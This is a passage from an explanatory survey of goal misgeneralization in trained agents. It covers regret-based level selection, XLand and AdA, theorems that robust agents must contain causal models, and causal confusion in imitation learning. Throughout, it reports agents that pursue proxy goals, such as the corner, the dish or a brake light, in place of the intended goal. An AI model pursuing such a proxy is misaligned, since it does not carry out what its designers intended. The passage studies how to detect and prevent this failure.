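Agents trained with domain randomization learned the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. Below these shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels and often achieved the proxy goal in distinguishing ones, so they had kept their skills.

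The regret-based methods usually worked with smaller shares of distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them learned the intended goal at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. Their adversaries had found the rare distinguishing levels and used them much more often than random sampling would. ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it the exact maximum reward achievable in each level. It was then highly robust in all three worlds at every positive share they tried, including one level in 100,000.

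Longer training also exposes an agent to more distinguishing levels, so the researchers tested whether it could achieve the same thing in Cheese on a Dish. With a share of 0.1%, domain randomization gradually overcame the wrong goal after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps didn't match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The regret-based runs took about twice as long on the same hardware, because the adversary has to try out levels before selecting them, but the longer domain randomization runs more than made up for that difference.

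In another version of the corner experiment, the cheese in the distinguishing training levels stayed within a square region around the corner. Agents trained with domain randomization did badly in the full maze for every region size, whereas the regret-based methods sometimes taught the agent to find cheese anywhere. Langosco and colleagues had varied the cheese's position within the region in all their training levels, so their experiment measured how widely the position has to vary. This version shows that it also matters how often the agent trains on levels where the position varies.

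### Why there is no standard dose

In the three small worlds, domain randomization was enough when it made up between 1% and 10% of training, depending on the world. In CoinRun, 2% greatly reduced the failure, but Langosco and colleagues tried no smaller positive share, so less might also have worked. An experiment with the dish suggests why the numbers from one world don't apply to another.

The agents saw each maze as several grids of zeros and ones, each marking where one kind of thing was. In the main experiment, one grid marked the cheese and six identical grids marked the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues added the copies to make the dish easier to learn about. When they used only one grid for the dish, all the methods were fairly robust, even with few distinguishing levels. The extra copies made domain randomization much more likely to produce agents that learned the wrong goal, but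 had little effect on the regret-based methods.

The copies added no information and left the reward unchanged. They altered only the agent's inductive bias, but this changed how much variety domain randomization needed. The 2% that worked in CoinRun may therefore not be enough elsewhere, especially where the proxy is more conspicuous. Selecting levels by regret partly avoids this problem because an agent that favours the dish has high regret wherever the dish and the cheese are apart.

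### When the adversary misses the failure

To calculate regret, the adversary needs to know the best achievable reward in each level. In a small maze a program can work this out. For Keys and Chests, the researchers' program compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. For most real tasks no such program exists, so they also tested an estimate based on experience:

estimated regret = highest reward ever achieved in the level − average reward of the current policy

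In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate of regret did worse than domain randomization, and its adversary did not favour the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain that an agent is unlikely to score highly by chance when chests are scarce, so the estimate of the best achievable reward is too low. If an agent could open three chests but has never opened more than one, its estimated regret is zero when it opens one. Estimated regret can reveal a mistake only if the agent has sometimes avoided that mistake, so it is least reliable for an agent that has always pursued the wrong goal.

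The adversary can also select only levels it is able to produce. With α = 0, PLR and the main version of ACCEL never encountered a distinguishing level and failed to teach the intended goal. The researchers then let ACCEL move the cheese anywhere in the maze or, in Keys and Chests, change the numbers of keys and chests. This version prevented the failure even when the original training distribution had no distinguishing levels.

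This bears on the disagreement between advocates of variety and advocates of causal models. The adversary worked without anyone identifying the corner as a proxy, but someone had to make the position of the cheese adjustable. If all cheese is yellow and no edit can change its colour, the adversary can't expose a mouse that pursues yellow things. The second theorem would still hold, but only for worlds with yellow cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the available situations, and suggest that simulators and learned models of the world will make a very wide range of them available for training.

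They also assume that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels. That was easy to ensure in the mazes, where the program checks whether the mouse has reached the cheese. In practice, the designers' reward may be wrong in exactly the unusual situations they did not anticipate. An adversary that searches for high regret would then make the agent train more on the faulty reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose that future methods treat the intended goal as uncertain in such cases.

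A further complication arises when the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose two levels look identical, but the cheese is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other. No policy can be right in both, so some regret is unavoidable. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can halt learning. Once the agent's regret in every level is no higher than this unavoidable amount, the adversary keeps selecting levels where the agent can't improve, even if the agent could still do better in others.

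An agent trained to minimize its maximum regret may keep pursuing a proxy goal if the regret from doing so is less than the unavoidable regret in the worst levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of their second theorem for this case. Its guarantee is weaker by the difference between the unavoidable regret in the worst distribution and the unavoidable regret in the distribution the agent meets in deployment. Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter objective that selects among the minimax regret policies, and an algorithm, ReMiDi, that continues learning where the ordinary method stagnates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement of this kind could close the gap in the guarantee.

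Even without hidden information, the trained agents were more reliable in some situations than in others. The researchers took one maze from Cheese in the Corner and tested each agent with the cheese in 122 squares. Better methods and larger shares of distinguishing levels increased the number of cheese positions for which the agent succeeded, but some agents still failed for certain positions. An average over many test levels can hide these failures for the same reason that average reward can hide them in training.

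Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect regret-based training to become more effective as AI improves, because a more capable adversary will be better at finding or constructing rare situations in which the agent fails. It is plausible that the search will improve in this way, but a better search doesn't correct a wrong reward, and it helps with unknown proxies only if the relevant features can vary.

### Varying the goal itself

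All these experiments keep the intended goal fixed and vary the situation. Another approach is to train one agent on a great many goals and tell it which one applies, much as a user gives instructions to a language model. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind did this in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), using XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world for up to three players.

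An XLand task consists of a landscape with movable objects, a goal for each player, and the behaviour of the other players. Goals are simple statements, such as "hold a purple sphere" or "be near a yellow sphere", or combinations of them using "and", "or" and "not". The agent sees its own goal in coded form and receives a reward of 1 at each moment the goal is satisfied. It does not see the reward, so in a new game it has to recognize success from the goal and the scene.

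This is an effective way to create distinguishing situations. In a room with a purple sphere and a yellow sphere, the right behaviour depends on which one is specified in the goal, so an agent that always goes for purple spheres will often fail. But this only protects against reliance on features that XLand varies independently. An agent could still rely on something that accompanies success in every task, whatever the goal.

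In one of the published examples, an agent trained on 700,000 games played Capture the Flag competently, although that game was not among them. The final agent obtained some reward in every test task that humans could solve. As in the small mazes, the choice of training tasks mattered. Stooke and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution of tasks did not succeed, and that they had to keep adjusting the tasks to the agent's performance. Unlike in the maze work, their aim was to keep improving the agent's abilities rather than to find evidence of a wrong goal.

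DeepMind's next version of this agent also had to discover how its world worked. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) presents AdA, short for Adaptive Agent, which trained in an extended version of XLand with over 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task could have its own rules for how objects transform. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they came close together. Some of these rules were hidden, so the agent had to experiment. It could attempt the same task several times, and it kept its memory when the world was reset between attempts.

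AdA also trained on tasks selected with a version of PLR, which estimated regret to find tasks at the edge of the agent's abilities. On new hand-designed tasks, it adapted about as quickly as trained human players, without further changes to its network. Unlike the earlier XLand agent, AdA received its previous reward as an input. In principle, such an agent could detect that a proxy no longer earned reward and try something else, but only if it still received a correct reward while in use.

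These results are mainly evidence of competence. Both projects measured how much reward the agent earned in new tasks. A high score shows that the agent satisfied the stated goal, which is evidence against a grossly wrong goal in those tasks. But earning "some reward" is a weak test, and a poor score could reflect either a wrong goal or a lack of skill. Telling these apart would require tasks in which a likely proxy conflicts with the stated goal.

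Such tests might start with the habits that Stooke and colleagues describe in their agent. The agent would remove an opponent who was holding an object relevant to the agent's goal, whatever the opponent intended to do. It also sought out other players to see what they were doing, even when its goal did not require this. Stooke and colleagues describe such habits as generally applicable rather than optimal for any particular task. The habits may have been useful across most of the training tasks, but an agent could carry them into a situation where they are harmful.

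More recent experiments test goals directly, but in much smaller worlds. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young's agents received no input that stated the current goal. Agents whose training goals had included more colours and shapes pursued more kinds of object in the tests. Adding training goals can therefore broaden what an agent pursues if nothing tells it which goal applies.

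## Must an agent that copes with every change have a causal model?

If varied training worked perfectly, it would produce an agent that does well however its world changes. The idea that such an agent must have a causal model, even if nobody tried to give it one, is older than modern machine learning. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which people usually take to mean that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem actually shows only that some optimal regulator responds to the system's state by a fixed rule, which may be trivial. A heavy doorstop, for example, keeps a door open in any wind without modelling the wind.

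Richens and Everitt show that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model, whatever its architecture and training. Earlier theory had worked out which causal knowledge an agent needs in new conditions if its only assumptions are causal ones. But a neural network has other inductive biases, which might be good enough without any causal knowledge, so Richens and Everitt wanted a stronger result that did not assume agents reason causally. How fully their result answers the question depends on what they mean by "large enough" and "learned".

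### Drawing a decision as a causal graph

They describe a decision problem with a causal influence diagram, a causal graph with three kinds of variable. Chance variables describe the environment, a decision variable represents the agent's choice, and a utility variable scores the result, as a reward does. Arrows into the decision show what the agent observes before choosing.

Suppose an agent has to guess which of two doors hides a piece of cheese. It gets a utility of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Each day one of two keepers hides the cheese, and the two have different habits about where to put it. In the diagram, an arrow runs from the keeper to the cheese, and arrows run from the cheese and the guess to the utility. No arrow runs into the guess, because the agent sees neither the keeper nor the cheese.

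The changes that the agent must cope with are local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a fixed function of that value alone. Putting the cheese behind the left door is a local intervention, and so is moving it from whichever door it is behind to the other one. Choosing the keeper according to where the cheese is would not be local. It would create a causal loop in this graph but not in some others, so one would already have to know the graph to tell whether it was allowed.

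Richens and Everitt also include changes that hide some of the agent's observations, and mixtures, which apply one intervention with some probability and another the rest of the time. Mixtures make the set of changes very large, because fixing every variable and varying the odds of each combination of values can produce any probability distribution over the environment's variables.

The theorems rest on two assumptions about the task:

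- The decision is unmediated, which means that it doesn't influence the utility by changing the environment. Guessing a door doesn't move the cheese, and labelling a photograph doesn't alter what is in it.
- The task is domain-dependent, which means that no single policy is best under every distribution of the environment's variables. The better door to guess depends on where the cheese usually is.

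### The three theorems

Theorem 1 applies to agents that act optimally under every mixture of local interventions. An observer who knows the agent's policy under each mixture, the utility function, and which variables exist can recover the causal graph and all the probabilities for everything upstream of the utility. This holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions require exact numerical coincidences, such as a variable that affects how widely an outcome varies but not its average, and so never changes the best decision.

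"Upstream of the utility" includes clues that matter only because the agent uses them. If the agent could smell the cheese through the door, the smell would affect the utility only by influencing the agent's guess. An agent that copes with changes to the smell must still know how smell and cheese are related, so the recovered model includes the smell too.

Theorem 2 relaxes the requirement of optimality. If the agent's regret never exceeds δ, the observer recovers an approximate model P′ in which every conditional probability satisfies

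|P′(v | direct causes of v) − P(v | direct causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

Here γ(0) = 0, and γ grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The recovered graph may miss weak influences, but every arrow in it represents a real one.

Theorem 3 is the converse. Given a causal model whose probabilities are all within a small ε of the true values, one can calculate policies for changed environments, and the regret of these policies grows in proportion to ε. An exact model gives optimal policies for any utility that depends on its variables. Under the two assumptions, an approximate causal model is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low regret under local interventions.

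The best decisions under every local change reveal all of a system's causal relations, including those between variables that the agent never observes. This is surprising because a policy specifies only which decision to make and seems to discard the calculations that led to it. Pearl's hierarchy also suggests that causal information is hard to get, since observing a system almost never reveals all its causal relations.

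### Recovering probabilities from guesses

The proof relies on finding the changes at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Let Y = 1 mean that the cheese is behind the right door, and suppose P(Y = 1) = 0.8. An observer who doesn't know this probability can work it out from the agent's guesses.

The observer tells the agent that somebody will apply do(Y = 0), putting the cheese behind the left door, with probability q, and will otherwise leave it alone. The cheese is then behind the right door with probability 0.8 × (1 − q). The agent should guess right as long as this is above one half, so its guess flips when

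0.8 × (1 − q) = 0.5, which gives q = 0.375

The observer tries different values of q until the guess flips at 0.375, and then reverses the calculation:

P(Y = 1) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8

Now suppose the agent is allowed a regret of 0.1. The expected reward for guessing right exceeds that for guessing left by 0.6 − 1.6q. The agent may choose either door as long as this difference is between −0.1 and 0.1, so the flip can come anywhere between q = 0.3125 and q = 0.4375, which makes the observer's estimate less precise.

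| Allowed regret | Where the guess may flip | Estimate of P(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.369 to 0.381 | 0.792 to 0.808 |
| 0.1 | 0.3125 to 0.4375 | 0.727 to 0.889 |

Ten times the regret gives roughly ten times the error, which is the linear growth in Theorem 2.

The same method recovers the arrows of the causal graph. Let X be 0 if the first keeper is on duty and 1 if the second is. The observer repeats the test under do(X = 0) and again under do(X = 1). If the optimal agent's guess flips at q = 1/6 with the first keeper and at q = 4/9 with the second, the cheese is behind the right door with probability 0.6 under the first keeper and 0.9 under the second. Changing the keeper changes where the cheese is likely to be, so X causes Y. If the keeper and the cheese were correlated only because both depended on the day of the week, the guess would flip at the same q under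 either keeper. When the agent has some regret, that regret might account for a small difference between the two values of q, so the recovered graph can lack weak influences.

The observer can then go one step further up the graph. With nobody interfering with the keepers, the cheese is behind the right door with probability 0.8. If the second keeper is on duty with probability x, then

0.6 × (1 − x) + 0.9 × x = 0.8, which gives x = 2/3

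The observer now knows how often each keeper works, although the agent has never seen a keeper and is rewarded only for finding cheese. The general proof continues like this, from the direct causes of the utility to their causes, until it has covered every upstream variable.

### How well the method works with imperfect agents

Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden variables, one of which caused the other, and a choice between two options. They calculated the better option under each change rather than training agents, and whenever the worse option was also within the regret bound, they picked between the two at random. They then tested whether the method could identify which variable was the cause.

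When the agent's regret could be as high as 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two options (measured before any change), the method found the right causal direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. So an agent can be well short of optimal and still reveal causal structure, at least in a world with two variables. The simulation doesn't test whether training produces agents this robust.

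*Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies three further assumptions that the proof of Theorem 2 uses without stating them. A near-optimal agent must still make one definite decision in each case. Its regret must be low for every observation it might make, not just on average. Its decisions must also flip at a single, slightly displaced point, though in principle they could switch back and forth in a complicated pattern.

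In the two-door example, switching back and forth does little harm, because every flip still lies between 0.3125 and 0.4375. Randomizing is more of a problem. When nobody interferes with the cheese, guessing left lowers expected reward by 0.6, so an agent that guesses left one time in six has an expected regret of only 0.1. An observer who mistook one of those guesses for the agent's settled choice would get the probability badly wrong.

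Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves related results for agents that randomize and whose regret is low only on average over a set of tasks. The proof treats each task as a bet between two incompatible outcomes. Suppose one bet wins with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. An agent that places the wrong bet a fraction w of the time wins with probability 0.75 − 0.5w, so its chance of winning is a proportion 2w/3 below the best possible. If this shortfall is at most 10%, the agent places the wrong bet at most 15% of the time. An observer who records how often the agent chooses each bet can therefore tell which one it favours, if the odds aren't too close to even.

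### Agents that change their environment

The assumption that decisions are unmediated excludes most reinforcement learning. A mouse in a maze affects its reward by changing its position, so the 2024 theorems don't cover any of the mazes or video games in which researchers have demonstrated goal misgeneralization. Richens and Everitt made the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs, and they expected that others could remove it.

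Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that an agent that can adapt to distribution shifts must still have learned a causal model of its environment even when its actions affect that environment. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which takes up space in a lane and so affects the flow of traffic and how other drivers behave. Ceriscioli and Mohan also provide an algorithm that extracts the causal model from an agent's optimal policies and can use causal knowledge the observer already has. Under certain conditions, a single robust agent is enough to recover the full model and work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

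### Agents with many goals

Another extension keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal, much as XLand gave one agent a great many goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that is given a goal and can see the whole state of its environment. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of δ up to depth n if its chance of achieving every goal of depth n or less is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance for that goal.

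Suppose that pulling a lever opens a gate 70% of the time, and that an agent must pull it ten times. Before it starts, the agent must bet that the gate will open either at most k times or more than k times. A good agent bets on "more than k" when k is 6 or less, because the gate opens at least seven times with a probability of about 0.65. When k is 7, it switches to "at most k". An observer who sees where the agent switches can infer that the lever works about 70% of the time. This switch has the same function as the flip in the two-door example.

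By asking such questions about every action in every state, the observer can recover the environment's transition probabilities, the chances that a given action in one state leads to each possible next state. If the true probability is P, the error is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.5 and an agent that always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.1 at a depth of 51 and 0.05 at a depth of 201. If the agent is only guaranteed to achieve its goals at least half as often as possible, the error is at most 0.1 at a depth of 101. Long-term competence thus requires an accurate model even if the agent often fails. The bound is less informative about rare events, because an error that is small in absolute terms can be much larger than the probability itself. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents good only at achieving immediate outcomes need no such model, because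 nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from their policies.

However, the recovered model is predictive and contains less causal information than the one in the 2024 theorems. Nayebi explains that the model gives the effects of the agent's own actions, if choosing an action counts as an intervention, but generally doesn't determine the causal relations between simultaneous events or answer counterfactual questions. For example, if pulling a lever lights a lamp and opens a gate, the model can predict both without showing whether the lamp's light triggers the gate. The agent might then be unable to predict what would happen if somebody unscrewed the lamp. The model also might not show whether the gate would have opened had the agent pulled a different lever on that occasion.

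Varying an agent's goals therefore can't replace varying its environment. An agent can learn to achieve a huge range of goals in one world without learning which of two features that always occur together causes the other. If designers want to protect an agent against correlations that break when something outside it changes, they need to train it on changes of that kind.

### When the agent isn't told what has changed

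In all these proofs, the agent receives the relevant information without having to detect it. The observer tells the agent at the two doors what q is, and Richens and Everitt's agents likewise receive a description of each change. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a companion to the post on the proof, compares this to having a sense organ outside the world's causal graph. Real agents have to notice changes through sensors that are themselves part of the world.

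Richens and Everitt reply that coping is easier when the agent is told what has changed. An agent that copes without being told could ignore the description, so the theorem applies to it as well. That is correct, but the theorem's condition is harder to satisfy when the agent isn't told. Whatever model it has, the agent can't cope with a secret change to the cheese unless its observations show what has changed, and it may need to remember those observations.

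Nayebi's results and Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* cover agents that see only part of their environment. Different hidden situations can produce the same observations, so an observer can't always recover the underlying probabilities. Nayebi instead proves that the agent's memory must distinguish between histories that lead to clearly different predictions, if its tasks test those predictions. Goyal and Yadav assume that the environment can restart, so the observer can bring about the same history repeatedly and test the agent after it. They recover a model of what the agent will observe next.

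Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that have to discover for themselves which version of an environment they are in. They prove that if a near-optimal agent has to pass through a place where two versions require different actions, its memory when it arrives must differ between the two versions.

They tested this in ForkWorld, a corridor that leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent sees its position and which arm it should reach. In one version of the world the up and down controls work normally, and in the other they are swapped. The agent can't tell from the corridor which version it is in, so it has to try a direction, see where it goes and turn back if necessary.

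An agent that always committed to one arm would succeed half the time. The agent without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, because it often dithered at the fork until time ran out. An agent that received a short window of recent positions and actions succeeded 88% of the time. Two agents with recurrent networks, which carry information forward from step to step, succeeded 75% and 78% of the time. An agent without memory that was told which controls applied always succeeded. A recurrent agent given the same information succeeded only 78% of the time, so the recurrent agents' failures may have come more from training than from a lack of information.

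Yamin and colleagues then tried to predict from each network's internal state whether the controls were swapped. When the agents first reached the fork, the predictions were no better than chance. After the agents had tried an arm and come back, the predictions were 97% to 100% accurate for the agents with memory and still 50% for the agent without it.

This shows that the agents remembered which controls applied, but remembering this one fact doesn't require a full model of the maze. A second theorem shows that if an agent's memory contains enough information to predict how well each action would serve a rich set of test goals, one can decode the local effects of its actions from that memory. In ForkWorld, a decoder trained on one recurrent agent's memory reduced the error in predicting the agent's next position at the fork from 46% to 17%.

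### What it means to have "learned" a model

In these theorems, an agent has learned a causal model if an observer can reconstruct the model from the agent's policy. Richens and Everitt call the policy and the model "informationally equivalent" because both contain the information needed to answer the same causal questions. This doesn't mean the agent represents the model anywhere or uses it to make decisions.

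The agent at the two doors could follow the rule "guess right unless q is above 0.375", with similar thresholds when the observer fixes the keeper. These rules don't contain the probability 0.8. The observer supplies the list of variables and the utility function, and does the division.

For this reason, *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* considers the term "world model" misleading. A world model, in the usual sense, is a part of the agent that represents the world and that the rest of the agent consults. The post compares the theorem to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in economics. If a person's choices between bets satisfy certain axioms, an economist can construct a utility function that those choices maximize, but the person need not have calculated any utilities. The post suggests calling what the observer recovers an "implicit behavioral causal world model", meaning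 the causal relations that the agent's choices imply among variables the observer has picked.

Whether this objection matters depends on what the model is for. An implicit model is enough to predict what an optimal agent will do under any of the changes covered, however the agent arrives at its decisions. It is less useful to engineers who hope to find a causal graph inside a network and edit it. A network could generate its answers from something compact that looks nothing like a causal graph, such as the thresholds in the door example. So even if a finite network cannot store a separate answer for each of infinitely many mixtures, it need not contain such a graph.

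Evidence that a network represents and uses a model has to come from inside the network. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network's internal state encoded the position of the pieces. When the researchers altered that encoding, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board, even for positions unlike any in training. Yamin and colleagues' probes provide part of this kind of evidence by showing that a network contains information, but they don't show that the network uses it.

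### Every change, or only a few

Even with this weak sense of "learned", the theorems change the dispute between advocates of varied training and advocates of causal models. If training reduces an agent's regret almost to zero under every local intervention, then by Theorem 2 an observer can recover an accurate causal model from the agent. If designers start with an accurate causal model instead, Theorem 3 lets them calculate a policy with almost no regret. In the limit, then, being robust to every change is equivalent to having a causal model and using it to choose actions. This equivalence takes the utility as given, so it doesn't explain how an agent comes to pursue that utility rather than another.

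The equivalence also limits what varied training can achieve. Suppose the training data show only how often two variables, such as a disease and a symptom, occur together. Such data are generally compatible with either one causing the other. An agent that coped with changes to both would reveal which is the cause, so no training method can guarantee such an agent from these data alone. Richens and Everitt describe this as a hidden causal discovery problem. The agent needs either data from changed environments or additional assumptions about how causes work.

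But the equivalence doesn't hold for every robust agent. The mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues are fully visible, so taking the shortest route to the cheese is best wherever the cheese tends to be. Such a task is not domain-dependent, because one rule is best under every distribution. A mouse can follow that rule perfectly without knowing what determines where the cheese is placed. It would need to know where the cheese is likely to be only if it had to choose a direction without seeing it. Richens and Everitt exclude such tasks because an agent needn't learn how its environment works if one policy is always best. So in some of the clearest successes of varied training, the agent didn't need the kind of causal model that the theorems describe.

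The theorems also imply little about agents that are robust to only a few changes. Suppose the observer at the two doors can test the agent only at q = 0, q = 0.2 and q = 0.6, and the agent makes the best guess each time, choosing the right door in the first two tests and the left door in the third. Its guess flips somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6, so the observer can infer only that the probability of the cheese being behind the right door is between 0.625 and 1. If nobody ever swaps the keepers, the observer can't even tell from the agent's guesses whether the keeper matters.

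Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to a smaller set of changes still have some causal knowledge, but their theorems don't establish how much. Nayebi points out more generally that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. For example, an agent that finds the coin anywhere in a CoinRun level might still ignore a coin of another colour, and the theorems don't rule this out.

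## How can an agent find out which feature causes its reward?

An agent that copes with every change must have the information in a causal model, but the theorems that establish this don't show how an agent could acquire it. The agent could watch events, act on its surroundings, copy an expert or compare several environments. Each of these helps only if the data would differ depending on which feature causes the reward.

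### What watching can't settle

Suppose a robot watches a lamp and a food dispenser. In 40% of trials the lamp lights up and food arrives, in 40% neither happens, in 10% only the lamp lights up, and in 10% only the food arrives. At least three mechanisms would produce these frequencies. The lamp may trigger the dispenser, the dispenser may trigger the lamp, or a hidden timer may control both.

| Mechanism | Chance of food after seeing the lamp light up | Chance of food after switching the lamp on by hand | Chance of light after running the dispenser by hand |
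|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp triggers dispenser | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Dispenser triggers lamp | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Hidden timer controls both | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A robot that only watches will estimate the 0.8 more and more precisely without learning which mechanism produces it. To learn that, it needs somebody to manipulate the lamp and the dispenser.

Bareinboim and colleagues turned Pearl's claim about the limits of passive observation into the causal hierarchy theorem, which *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates. For almost every causal model, knowing everything about which things occur together still leaves some questions about interventions unanswered. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) says that one can always find a second model that gives the same answers about observations but different answers about interventions. "Always" is slightly too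 strong, because the theorem allows exceptions, but these have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being one.

Even infinite observational data generally narrow the possible causal graphs only to a group that all imply the same statistical independences. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of simple models with yes-or-no variables and calculates how much information such data leave missing. In these models, the missing information grows with the square of the number of variables, so ten times as many variables leave roughly a hundred times as much missing.

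The theorem applies to inference without further assumptions. If the robot could see the timer and knew that nothing else influenced both devices, it could compare trials with the same timer setting and work out the lamp's effect without touching the lamp. But the robot can't establish from the frequencies alone that it has seen everything relevant.

### When acting helps

An agent that can switch the lamp on has an advantage over one that watches. The advantage disappears if nothing it can do separates the candidate causes. Suppose an agent in CoinRun's original training levels, where the coin is always at the end wall, considers two hypotheses: that touching the coin brings the reward, and that reaching the wall does. By Bayes' rule, each attempt changes the odds between them as follows:

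new odds = old odds × P(result | action, coin brings reward) / P(result | action, wall brings reward)

When the coin is at the end of the level, next to the wall, an agent either reaches both or falls into a pit and reaches neither. The hypothesis that the coin causes the reward and the hypothesis that the wall does therefore predict the same result for every action. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds don't change even after a million attempts. If the coin were halfway along the level, a single run that missed it and reached the wall would be enough to distinguish the hypotheses, because the wall hypothesis predicts a reward of 10 and the coin hypothesis predicts none.

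While the coin stays at the wall, the most that any method of causal inference can do is notice that the question is open.

### Imitators that see too much

Agents that learn by copying an expert have a related problem: they need to know which features of the situation cause the expert's actions, rather than which cause a reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera shows the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Since braking usually lasts for a while, the light strongly predicts that the driver will still be braking a moment later, and the network can learn to brake when the light is on. When the network drives the car itself, the light doesn't come on until it has braked, so it fails to brake for a pedestrian. A network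 that never sees the dashboard has to learn when to brake from the road.

More information can therefore make an imitator perform worse. De Haan and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of the car's recent path.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
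| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with the history predicted the expert's actions better on recordings it had not trained on but drove much worse, so an ordinary held-out test would have picked the wrong network.

De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect deliberately in five tasks: driving a car up a hill, controlling a simulated one-legged hopper, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They showed the imitator the expert's previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a small symbol on the screen. Imitators that saw this action either needed many more demonstrations to match those that didn't, or never matched them.

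Their repair has two stages. It starts by learning many candidate explanations of the expert at once, and then intervenes to choose between them:

1. Describe the situation by n features, and let a mask G, a list of n ones and zeros, state which of them the policy may use.
2. Train a single network on the expert's actions with a new random mask each time. The network computes π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G), where ⊙ multiplies item by item, so a zero hides a feature. It thereby learns a policy for each of the 2ⁿ possible masks.
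3. Run the policy with one mask for a whole episode and record the total reward.
4. Fit a weight to each feature by linear regression, according to how much its inclusion raises the reward. Choose later masks with probability proportional to exp(w · G), and finally keep the most probable one.

The regression makes the search manageable because it has to estimate only 14 weights for the hopper, whose 14 features give 16,384 possible masks. After tens of episodes in the hill and hopper tasks, this method found the correct features and performed almost as well as an imitator without the misleading clue. A rival method, which trains an imitator to produce behaviour that a second network can't distinguish from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to match it on the hopper. For the Atari games, another network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. The method then restored the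 lost performance in Pong and UpNDown, and part of it in Enduro.

The repair needs a reward that is correct in situations where the masks lead to different behaviour. Such situations arise naturally in driving, because a policy that brakes only once the brake light is on soon does badly. In CoinRun's original levels, a policy that uses only the coin and one that uses only the wall would get the same reward, so step 4 could not distinguish them. The features must also correspond to separate things in the world. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the hill task's features with a random rotation, the average reward fell from −137 to −145.

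Later methods get the missing information from other sources. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look while they perform the task, assuming that they look at what matters. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the state in which each episode begins and uses the results to decide which features to hide from the imitator. This method doesn't require knowing the expert's reward or asking the expert further questions. It may hide more features than necessary, though varying the starting state more reduces this problem. In tests on balancing a pole and moving a simulated arm, its imitator performed nearly as well as one trained after researchers had removed the misleading features by hand.

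An expert may also see something that the learner can't. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies this in 12 Atari games with part of the screen hidden from the learner. In Boxing, for example, the learner sees only the left half of the ring. An expert's punch may succeed because of something on the right, so the learner can't tell from the demonstrations whether the same punch would work for it. The paper modifies DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to allow for such hidden influences. In all 12 games, the modified version beat the ordinary versions, including one that trained without the expert's data.

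### Learning to experiment

De Haan and colleagues designed their procedure for finding causes by hand. Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn such a procedure from reward alone in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019). They gave the agent a new causal puzzle in every episode, so to succeed it had to learn a method of finding answers rather than a fixed answer.

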